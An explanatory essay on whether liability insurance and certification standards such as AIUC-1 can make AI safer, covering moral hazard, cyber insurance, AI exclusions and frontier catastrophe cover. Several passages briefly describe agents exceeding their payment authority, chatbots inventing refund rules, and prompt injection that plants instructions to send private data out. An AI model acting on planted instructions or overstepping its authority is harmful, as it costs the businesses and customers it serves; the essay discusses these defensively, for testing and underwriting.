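# Can insurance and underwriting standards govern AI safety better than regulation?

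## How insurers can make an industry safer, and what cyber insurance showed

A company with liability insurance pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays the damages the company owes to others, up to a policy limit. Because claims cost the insurer money, it has a reason to care how safely its customers behave. Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much this improves safety. Some hold that insurers set and enforce safety rules much as a government agency does, but with better information and quicker revisions. Others hold that insurance mainly pays for harm and sometimes causes more of it. The growth of artificial intelligence has revived the argument, and a number of startup founders, insurers and scholars expect insurers to make AI companies test and secure their systems sooner than legislatures will. Skeptics reply that insurers cannot measure the most serious risks, and that companies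 will change their conduct only under mandatory rules.

### The tools of an insurer

The classic account of insurers as regulators is Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing regulation* (2012). During underwriting, an insurer can turn an applicant away, require a safety practice before selling a policy, or charge careful customers less. Florida home insurers give discounts for clips that hold a roof down in a hurricane, and some environmental insurers take up to 30 percent off for firms that join a private safety scheme with on-site audits. A deductible makes the policyholder pay the first part of any loss. While the policy runs, the insurer can inspect, and after an accident it can investigate and refuse to pay if the policyholder broke the terms. Insurers also fund safety research and lobby governments for stricter rules, which affects people who never bought a policy.

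*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects several reasons for insurers to reduce risk, even though an insurer with no risks to cover would have no customers. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed premium, it keeps the money it would have paid on any claim it prevents. Lower losses also let it charge less than its rivals, and a customer's willingness to take precautions helps it tell safer customers from riskier ones. Cristian Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and has a commercial stake in whether insurance can make AI safer. He did the research before joining, with other funding.

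These tools have little effect unless someone is legally liable for the harm. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that an AI company that does not expect courts to hold it liable has no reason to buy liability cover. A law that only requires insurance does not solve this, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. A harm that no victim can sue over does not affect the premium, however bad it is.

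In *Insuring AI* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2022), the legal scholar Anat Lior built her case for insurance as AI regulation around the same dependence. She takes no position on the best liability regime overall, but says that strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the injurer was careless, would best equip insurers to regulate businesses that use AI. Those businesses would buy policies because they expected lawsuits, and would then have to meet their insurers' conditions. Lior would extend existing policies to AI, because AI systems mostly take over activities that insurers already cover, such as driving, and because she thinks regulators and insurers lack the knowledge and time to design a new kind of policy. Her model is Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018, which extended ordinary motor insurance to self-driving cars. Her 2023 slides, also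 titled *Insuring AI*, describe insurance as a complement to tort law, legislation and other regulation, and list missing data and moral hazard among its drawbacks.

### Moral hazard and the net regulatory effect

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A company whose insurer pays for its lawsuits has less reason to spend money on avoiding them. Insurance makes an industry safer only if it more than offsets this effect, and Trout's model describes when it can.

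The model starts from an imaginary world without insurance, in which everyone is rational and well informed and courts enforce liability exactly as the law intends. Firms in that world add precautions until the next one would cost as much as the harm it prevents. In the real world, various distortions move care away from that level, usually below it. Insurance lowers care further through moral hazard, and a higher policy limit makes this worse, but the insurer's inspections, conditions and research raise care. If they raise it more than moral hazard lowers it, there is less harm than there would be without insurance, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. Insurance therefore cannot improve on the choices of firms that already take the right amount of care, because there is no distortion for it to correct.

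The best-known distortion arises when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Suppose a firm worth $10 million sells a product that has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 million of damage. A precaution that halves the chance costs $300,000 a year. It spares society an expected $500,000, so it is worth buying, but it saves the firm only $50,000 because the firm can't lose more than its $10 million. If the law requires the firm to carry $100 million of cover, a premium equal to the expected loss is $1 million, and the precaution would cut that to $500,000. The firm then buys the precaution, provided that the insurer can see it and lowers the price. If the insurer can't see it, the premium stays at $1 million either way, and the firm no longer has even its own $10 million at stake. The law also has to make the insurance compulsory, since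 the firm has little reason to insure against debts it could never pay.

Trout lists other distortions, including races for market share, hopes of a government bailout, overconfidence, and safety research that also benefits competitors. He expects insurers to do the most good where accidents are rare and large and harm outsiders. Unlike outsiders, customers can take their business elsewhere when a product hurts them.

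The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often make an industry safer than it would be without insurance. A policy with a deductible may lead to fewer accidents than a policy without one, but still more than no policy at all. The deductible then only limits harm that the insurance itself caused, so Abraham and Schwarcz regard it as a gap in coverage rather than a safety tool. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behavior out of proportion to its size. He accepts that insurers have often failed, for example by underpricing risk to win customers or by coaching employers to avoid discrimination suits without making the workplace fairer.

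The studies he cites do not settle how often insurers succeed. One found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers took out car insurance. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount became 30 percent safer.

The clearest figures come from fuel storage tanks. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that a change in the law moved tank owners from government cleanup funds to private insurance, with premiums that varied by risk. Accidents fell by more than 20 percent, and researchers estimated that owners in Michigan avoided 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving $400 million in cleanup. This is good evidence that cover priced by risk prevents more accidents than cover that is not. It does not answer Abraham and Schwarcz, because the owners already had a form of cover before the change.

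### Fire, electricity, factories and cars

Proponents of insuring AI rely heavily on historical examples. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit Benjamin Franklin with ending Philadelphia's fire crisis in the 1700s "not through regulation but through market incentives". (Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded AIUC.) The mechanism is plausible, because a brick house also protects the houses next door. Its owner ignores that benefit when deciding what to build, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the added protection. However, the account doesn't compare fires with and without the insurer. Trout (2026) adds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that Philadelphia's fire insurers also improved firefighting equipment, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the incentives.

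In American housing today, private organizations write model building codes, and state and local governments adopt some version of them. Insurers rate the quality of each community's code and how well officials enforce it, and may use the rating to set premiums. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that these ratings put pressure on local governments that would otherwise face little. Insurers can therefore influence codes and their enforcement, but builders have to obey a code because a government enacted it.

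Electricity is the best precedent for insurers writing standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the hazards of the new technology, and that property insurers paid to develop standards and certificates for electrical equipment. In this account, they did not wait for a legislature to act. But founding a laboratory doesn't show that it reduced harm, and the paper gives no estimate of the fires or deaths it prevented.

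American lawmakers made factory employers clearly liable for workplace injuries through workers' compensation laws in the 1910s, before insurers' inspectors and safety engineers went to work. Injury rates then fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout describes the same sequence and uses it to argue for clear liability. We can't tell from this figure how much of the decline came from the insurers' engineering, how much from employers responding to their new costs, and how much from better machinery that would have arrived anyway. The history is consistent with the view that insurance works well on top of strict liability, but it doesn't support using insurance in place of law.

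Three car insurers with about 80 percent of the market could agree to fund a research institute, which hundreds of millions of drivers could hardly have done. Insurers were also rating how well cars protect people in a crash long before the federal road safety agency did. Trout says that these ratings and the insurers' lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But the insurers' work he describes began only after the Second World War, so it can't account for any decline before then. The insurers also lobbied for a government mandate on airbags. Trout calls this degree of cooperation between insurers the exception.

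### Twenty years of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a better test for AI than any of these, because the technology is closer and officials wrote down in advance what they hoped insurers would do. It too began with a statute, a 2002 California law that was the first in America to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Customers who received the notices sued, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a meeting that the Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 on how to make this market grow. Officials expected insurers to learn from their claims which defenses worked, give discounts to companies that used them, and revise their demands every year at renewal, far faster than any agency could write a rule.

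Daniel Schwarcz, the skeptic who also wrote with Abraham, and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, say that the cyber insurance market grew but did not bring the other expected benefits. The first problem they describe is a lack of good data. Companies mostly had no duty to report attacks other than thefts of personal information, and they had good reasons to hide them, so insurers could not tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. Old claims also predicted new ones poorly, because attackers change their methods when defenses improve. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

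Insurers also had trouble judging individual customers. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) while leaving it switched off on some old accounts. Closer inspection costs money and annoys customers, who can switch to a rival that checks less. So most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spent heavily on security paid about the same as a careless one of its size, and could conclude that its insurer placed little value on that spending.

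After a cyberattack, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that the lawyer may not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because plaintiffs could use the record in court. This protects the policyholder from damages but deprives the insurer of the information it needs to find out which safeguards work. In Trout's model, the insurer has reduced liability without reducing harm, which Trout calls the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. He proposes disclosure rules, so that there is less to conceal, and liability without proof of fault, so that evidence of carelessness matters less.

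On most other points, he thinks Schwarcz and Wolff are too gloomy. He writes that insurers now require controls such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for intruders. They have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the relevant information. This scanning directly addresses the complaint about questionnaires, at least for weaknesses that a scan can detect, but it began only after insurers had been selling cyber cover for well over a decade.

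Trout also argues that crude premiums still do some good. If the price depends on a company's size, its sector and how widely it deploys a product, a company that expands a risky activity pays more, even if its insurer knows nothing about its precautions. The premium works like a tax on the activity. This is a fair point, and Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence does not refute it, but it holds only to the extent that the measure used to set the premium rises with the risk. If a premium is based on revenue, a hospital that connects a thousand more devices to its network without earning more pays nothing extra. For AI, the scale of deployment would be a closer proxy for risk. The premium also has to be high enough for companies to notice, and insurers competing for customers keep cutting it.

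### Profit and safety

Trout argues that insurers can price cyber risk, citing the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, but the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4 percent. Ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, because criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work and almost nobody had foreseen it. That explanation is weaker for the part of the ransomware surge that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019, before the pandemic.

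The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Trout himself says that insurers usually aim for a loss ratio between 40 and 60 percent, and that anything below 40 suggests they are charging too much. He also grants that the profits are partly due to exclusions, the clauses that remove certain losses from a policy, and that good overall results are little evidence that each customer pays the right price. More importantly, an insurer can lower its loss ratio without preventing any break-ins, by raising prices or narrowing its cover.

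American cyber insurers' results worsened in 2025 even though the average policy produced fewer claims. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, summarizes data from the state insurance regulators. The loss ratio rose from 48.7 percent in 2024 to 53 percent in 2025, and falling prices are a large part of the reason. Claims rose by 20 percent, but the number of policies rose by 33 percent, so claims per policy fell by roughly a tenth. That drop may mean only that the new customers were smaller or less exposed than the old ones.

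As of 2026, there is little evidence on whether insurers reduce breaches. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, writes that cyber insurers influence their clients' security, but the figure it gives alongside this is about paying claims: 92 percent of the potential losses that clients reported fell within their cover. The insurer Coalition has more relevant data, from over 100,000 policyholders. According to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), the share of them making a claim rose by 3 percent in 2025, to 1.54 percent, while the average claim fell by 19 percent, to $116,000. These figures imply that losses per policyholder fell by about 17 percent. Coalition credits better security and faster response, though it has a commercial interest in that explanation. Coalition (2026) also says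 that businesses are now twice as likely to suffer a cyber incident as they were five years ago.

*Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* presents an economic model in which firms that buy insurance usually spend less on preventing breaches and do more to limit the damage afterwards. Coalition's figures, which show more frequent but cheaper incidents, roughly fit this model but don't confirm it, because attackers may have become more active. Testing the model would require comparing breaches at similar firms with and without insurance, but neither the regulators' data nor Coalition's includes uninsured firms.

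The market can still grow despite all this. Abraham has doubts about insurers as regulators, but he and Sharkey predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that insurance written specifically for AI will develop much as cyber insurance did. They think worries about whether AI is insurable are exaggerated or unwarranted. The record of cyber insurance leaves doubt about whether this growth will make AI any safer.

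The two camps nearly agree on mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require it, along with audits and tests, and they praise California's SB 53 for its reporting duties. Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe incidents because insurers need the data. The United States did not pass a general cyber incident reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's breach notice law. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay partly on the belief that insurers would collect the information themselves. They expect insurers to cope with some AI risks, such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. They are much less hopeful about AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, because mistakes such as placing a wrong order or sending money to the wrong account may leave no trace that outsiders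 can count.

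## Certified and insured AI agents, and the insurers that exclude AI

Insurers started selling cover for AI agents before anyone had a good count of the mistakes agents make. Fortune (2025) reported in July that AIUC had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certificates for agents. Its founders, Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, argued that month in their essay *Underwriting Superintelligence* that standards, audits and insurance reinforce one another. A standard sets out which safeguards an agent needs, an audit checks that they work, and an insurer loses money if the audit was wrong.

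The insurer's money matters because audits are easy to do badly. By some estimates more than 500 firms in Britain offer to vouch for AI systems, and Trout and colleagues write that few if any of them hold certification from the national accreditation body. These firms earn their fees whether or not the system later fails, but an insurer that trusts a worthless certificate has to pay the claims. A good audit also gives the insurer documents and test results that its underwriters would otherwise have to request. It is hard to get a standard started because companies have little reason to adopt it until insurers reward them for doing so, which insurers can't do until some companies have adopted it. AIUC built all the parts at once, so one company now has several roles that are usually separate.

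### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, divided into 130 controls, according to *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* by Jack Limebear. Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and uses it in its marketing. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Half of the controls are mandatory and the rest depend on what the agent can do, so a voice agent faces tests that a coding agent does not.

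AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that tries to pay a refund without authority. Under AIUC-1, the company deploying the agent has to restrict which payment tools it can use, limit its transactions and record every tool call. The company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions, as a supplementary control. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, and the report records what failed and how the company fixed it.

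Certification takes four to eight weeks. It starts with a review of the company's safeguards, and the company must close any gaps found. AIUC then attacks the live system to look for data leaks, unsafe actions and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). An outside auditor reviews all the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman was the first firm AIUC authorized as an auditor, and BSI now audits operational controls. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors must examine production code, configuration and logs as well as written policies. The certificate lasts a year, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and can revise the standard just as often.

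Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives, which differ from it most clearly on hallucinations. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention them, and its publisher will probably revise it only about every five years. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST recommends safeguards against them, but it is voluntary and nobody certifies compliance with it. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI has only a general control on invalid outputs. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against source documents, and requires an agent to reach a set score in testing. Because it is so detailed, AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the others and keeps changing. Four of the paper's authors are affiliated with AIUC (three, according to its conflict-of-interest note), but readers can check the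 comparison because it uses the published text of each standard.

Even quarterly testing leaves gaps, because a company could change its agent's model, prompt and tools the day after a test. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that each of these changes should trigger a fresh assessment of the parts it affects.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs (2026) announced on February 11 that it had become the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Its voice agents answer customers' calls, make sales and schedule appointments for other businesses. To earn the certificate, the agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The tests were modeled on real failures such as hallucinations and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text an agent reads.

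ElevenLabs's example of an insured risk is an agent giving a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, says that the policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leakage, and that traditional insurers back it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, says AIUC writes cover of up to $50 million per customer, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less. ElevenLabs did not name the insurers in its announcement, and it did not publish the policy limit, the premium, any claims, or the share of the 5,835 tests that its agents passed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it paid a lower premium because its agents tested well, and AIUC's whole argument depends on insurers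 setting premiums that way.

It is also unclear how far a policy like this covers hallucinations. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including its hallucinations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 percent of the enterprise market for such models, so a single fault could cause losses at thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer that followed this advice would pay if a company's own settings led its agent to misstate a refund rule, but not if the model had made the rule up. Trout and colleagues admit that it is often impossible to tell which happened without detailed logs. ElevenLabs did not say whether its policy contains this exclusion.

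### Lawsuits and missed targets as triggers

Other insurers pay out for different kinds of failure. Armilla (2025) launched an AI liability policy in April 2025. The company designs and sells the cover, and Chaucer and other insurers in the Lloyd's of London market carry the risk. CSIS lists hallucinations, inaccuracies, underperformance and regulatory violations among the failures the policy covers. Armilla has since raised its limit to $25 million, and says every policy includes an independent certification of the customer's system, informed by more than 500 earlier evaluations. As with AIUC, someone tests the customer's system before an insurer takes on the risk.

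Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes how Chaucer combines the Armilla policy with up to $10 million of its own cyber cover. The cyber policy covers breaches and outages, and the Armilla policy covers liability for the AI system. An attacker who persuades an agent to hand over customer records has arguably caused both kinds of loss, and the two policies have different limits. The cover from Testudo, which entered the market in January 2026, has a simpler trigger, which is litigation over a company's use of generative AI.

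Munich Re's aiSure can pay a customer without a lawsuit. According to CSIS, the insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for one particular use of AI, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lender's screening tool is supposed to misread at most 2 percent of mortgage applications but misreads 5 percent. The lender can claim as soon as it has measured the shortfall. This avoids much of the trouble that Schwarcz and Wolff expect with agents, because the parties have agreed in advance to count the mistakes. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018, long before the other products appeared.

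A single error rate can describe a tool that does one task with a right answer, but not an agent that books travel, writes to suppliers and moves money. A performance target that the customer helped to choose may also leave out harm to third parties. Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees to become a smaller part of AI insurance over time.

CSIS puts the limit for specialty AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times more, and think insurers could offer policies worth billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data and standards.

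### Can the insurer see the safeguard?

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that starts from the expected loss, which is how much the customer uses the system, times the chance of an error per use, times the cost of an error. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of correlated losses, and adds a profit margin.

Suppose an AI agent handles a million conversations a year and makes one $5,000 error in every 100,000. The expected annual loss from those ten errors is $50,000. A safeguard that halves the errors lowers the expected loss by $25,000, so an insurer could cut the premium by at least that much and be no worse off. If the safeguard costs the company $15,000 a year, the discount makes it worth buying. But the insurer will only offer the discount if it can verify that the safeguard works.

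Testing is a poor way to verify it when errors are this rare. If the insurer ran 5,835 ordinary conversations, the number of tests in the ElevenLabs certification, it would have a 94 percent chance of seeing no errors from the agent without the safeguard and a 97 percent chance with it. It would need about 300,000 conversations without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. AIUC's tests are attacks, which provoke failures far more often than ordinary use does, so they are good for finding weaknesses but don't measure how often an agent fails in ordinary use. Trout and colleagues would use attacks to estimate how bad a failure could get, and realistic simulations to estimate how often one happens.

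They also suggest that insurers collect usage data from the companies that supply the models, much as some car insurers collect driving data. Insurers could then charge by the number of conversations, which would be an improvement on charging by revenue. However, they would not know how many of those conversations went wrong unless somebody also checked the answers.

Some differences between systems are large enough for testing to find. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because some companies had better safeguards. An underwriter can also learn a lot by asking what an agent has permission to do. One rule of thumb is that an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data,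 and communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes. An attacker needs the agent to have all three to plant an instruction that sends private data out of the company.

Public counts of AI incidents and lawsuits are rising, but they are a limited guide to pricing insurance because they don't account for usage or the size of claims. CSIS cites an estimate of about 800 AI-related consumer lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140 percent in a year, and a Stanford count of 362 AI incidents, up 55 percent. AIUC estimates that between 2023 and 2025 its index of incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per use fell by around 80 percent. Trout and colleagues warn that the data behind this estimate are too noisy for strong conclusions. Meanwhile, the largest claims have grown. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over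 a refund policy that its chatbot invented, and Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries. An insurer could therefore lose money on one large claim even if claims per use fall.

### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Most companies that use AI have never bought a policy like Armilla's. They rely on silent coverage, which means their general liability, professional or cyber policies cover AI losses because the wording doesn't exclude them. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. This is about the worst possible arrangement for safety. It creates moral hazard with nothing to offset it, because the insurer has not asked about the agent, inspected it or charged for it.

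Many underwriters may not know how much risk they have taken on. Nearly half of those surveyed in the Lloyd's market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate Deloitte survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The underwriters' customers may manage AI risk better than the average business, though Trout and colleagues doubt this explains the whole gap.

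Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS describes a clause filed by the insurer W.R. Berkley that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a policyholder could lose cover because a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved. In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Its subsidiary ISO drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers build on. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that one of the exclusions, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". He expects disputes over how far this reaches. One risk he says worries insurers is an AI vision system that passes thousands of defective products on a production line, and a court might have to decide whether "pass" is a response. In July 2026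 ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

The number of policies that now exclude AI is harder to establish. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. But insurers may not use the exclusions they are allowed, so the number of customers who have lost cover could be much lower than these figures suggest. AIG and Great American both filed, for example, but AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. A search for AI exclusions could also miss some lost cover, because insurers can quietly narrow cover by changing definitions elsewhere in a policy, as the law firm Fenwick points out.

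CSIS also reproduces a grid of 14 AI risks and eight types of corporate insurance that marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap in coverage, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given risk, and nobody expects an employment policy to pay for a data breach.

Trout and colleagues regard exclusions as a healthy correction. Once general policies stop covering AI losses, a company that wants protection has to buy separate AI cover, and the insurer selling it can inspect the system and set conditions. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts this kind of "repurchase demand". In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it, though respondents did not have to act on their answers.

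CSIS argues, more pessimistically, that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing coverage, because many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they cannot insure. Its main example is the tankers that stopped carrying Iranian oil after sanctions cut off their insurance in 2012. Those tankers needed proof of insurance to dock at nearly every major oil port. But a company can deploy an AI agent without proof of insurance unless a customer demands it, so many companies will probably keep using AI without cover.

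The effect of losing silent coverage on safety depends on the company. A large firm has to pay for its agents' mistakes itself, so it has more reason to prevent them. A small firm may not have enough money to pay damages, so it gains little extra reason to be careful, and the people it harms lose the insurer that would have paid them. Small firms also get little help from their suppliers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, although it does protect customers against intellectual property claims. Some of the new insurance doesn't cover these firms either. The insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, which excludes those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

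### Who checks AIUC, and whether certificates prevent losses

AIUC writes the standard, runs the test attacks, accredits the auditors and arranges the insurance, and it earns more when more companies certify. It has reasons to make the tests hard enough to impress buyers and easy enough for customers to pass. Customers have some influence too. ElevenLabs helps shape the requirements for voice agents and holds a certificate for meeting them. It may well know more about the risks of voice agents than anyone else, but it also has an interest in requirements it already meets.

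Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, replies that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game". This is only partly convincing. If traditional insurers carry the risk, they pay the claims, and ElevenLabs did not disclose whether AIUC pays any share. The better safeguard is that those insurers can stop accepting AIUC-1 if certified agents turn out to be expensive to insure. However, this works only after enough claims have come in, and it does not protect against harms that never become claims.

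Nobody has shown that certified agents cause fewer losses, although Trout and colleagues write that a standard has to reduce harm to be credible. The lack of evidence is unsurprising, since the first policy tied to AIUC-1 dates from February 2026, but it means that discounts for certification are currently based on engineering judgment. That judgment is often reasonable. For example, insurers don't need claims history to know that an agent that cannot issue refunds above $100 will not issue one for $10,000. The benefit of hallucination filters and resistance to new attacks is much less certain.

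The best precedent for closing this gap comes from anesthesia. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong and wrote better practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted them. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the project was not the only cause. Its practices were based on actual claims, while AIUC-1 has had to draw on public incidents and lists of known attacks.

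For AI agents, a comparable study would need claims per conversation for certified and uncertified agents doing similar work. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report AI policies separately, including premiums and loss ratios. Those figures would show whether the cover is profitable. Testing whether certification prevents harm would also require insurers to report which customers were certified and how much each used its agents.

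## Insuring catastrophes caused by frontier AI

A company that deploys AI agents can buy up to about $50 million of dedicated cover. The companies that train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face much larger claims and have struggled to insure them. In October 2025, Dey (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the lawsuits it faced. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies that supply models.

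OpenAI considered insuring itself with investors' money, possibly through a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* puts those funds at roughly $60 billion. Anthropic was already using some of its own money to pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) confirms that insurance did not pay for all of it. Anthropic has also given indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit.

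In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its insurance might be inadequate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its statement that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the company doubts insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence on its own. Kalinich's remark is better evidence because brokers earn money when insurers sell cover.

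### What a developer could pay itself

In 2025, Trout thought that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily pay $20 billion in damages, that most frontier AI startups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if they kept their investors' confidence. He used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic. By May 2026, its investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

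*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash when it filed and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. Its reported loss of about $80 billion for that period came from an accounting change in the value of notes it had issued. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15 percent of its cash. But Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and if a disaster destroyed its revenue, its suppliers would compete with the victims for its remaining money.

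The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that a firm takes too little care when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Anthropic can now pay any sum that insurers could plausibly cover, which changes that argument. Neither Anthropic nor its insurers could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

### Why private cover runs out

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and hardly ever more than $20 million. If one fault in a widely used model triggers all the claims at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much capital to survive the bad year. Claims from an AI catastrophe would be correlated in this way, and the catastrophe could also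 lead to claims on the insurer's property, health and cyber policies.

Insurers' capital is limited. Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, which has to support every home, car and factory policy in the country. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and he estimates that a company could get at most about $20 billion of coverage by combining several policies.

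AI developers cannot buy cover close to that ceiling. Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year, compared with the 2 to 3 percent he uses as a typical rate for property and casualty insurance. At those rates, $300 million of catastrophe cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Developers can't rely on their ordinary policies either, because these almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

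EconoFact also blames a lack of reliable data on past incidents. Trout finds this complaint misleading, because every new risk starts without a loss history and insurers can test an AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear reactor. However, a test of whether a model will help with a dangerous request doesn't measure how often someone would use that help to cause a disaster, or how many people would die.

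### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would use the courts to address harms that no insurer can cover. He explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that, under current law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer skipped an established precaution. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk of driving such a large car. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards could fail. Weil would apply strict liability, as courts do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems safe, so a developer that follows best practice may still need to wait before releasing one.

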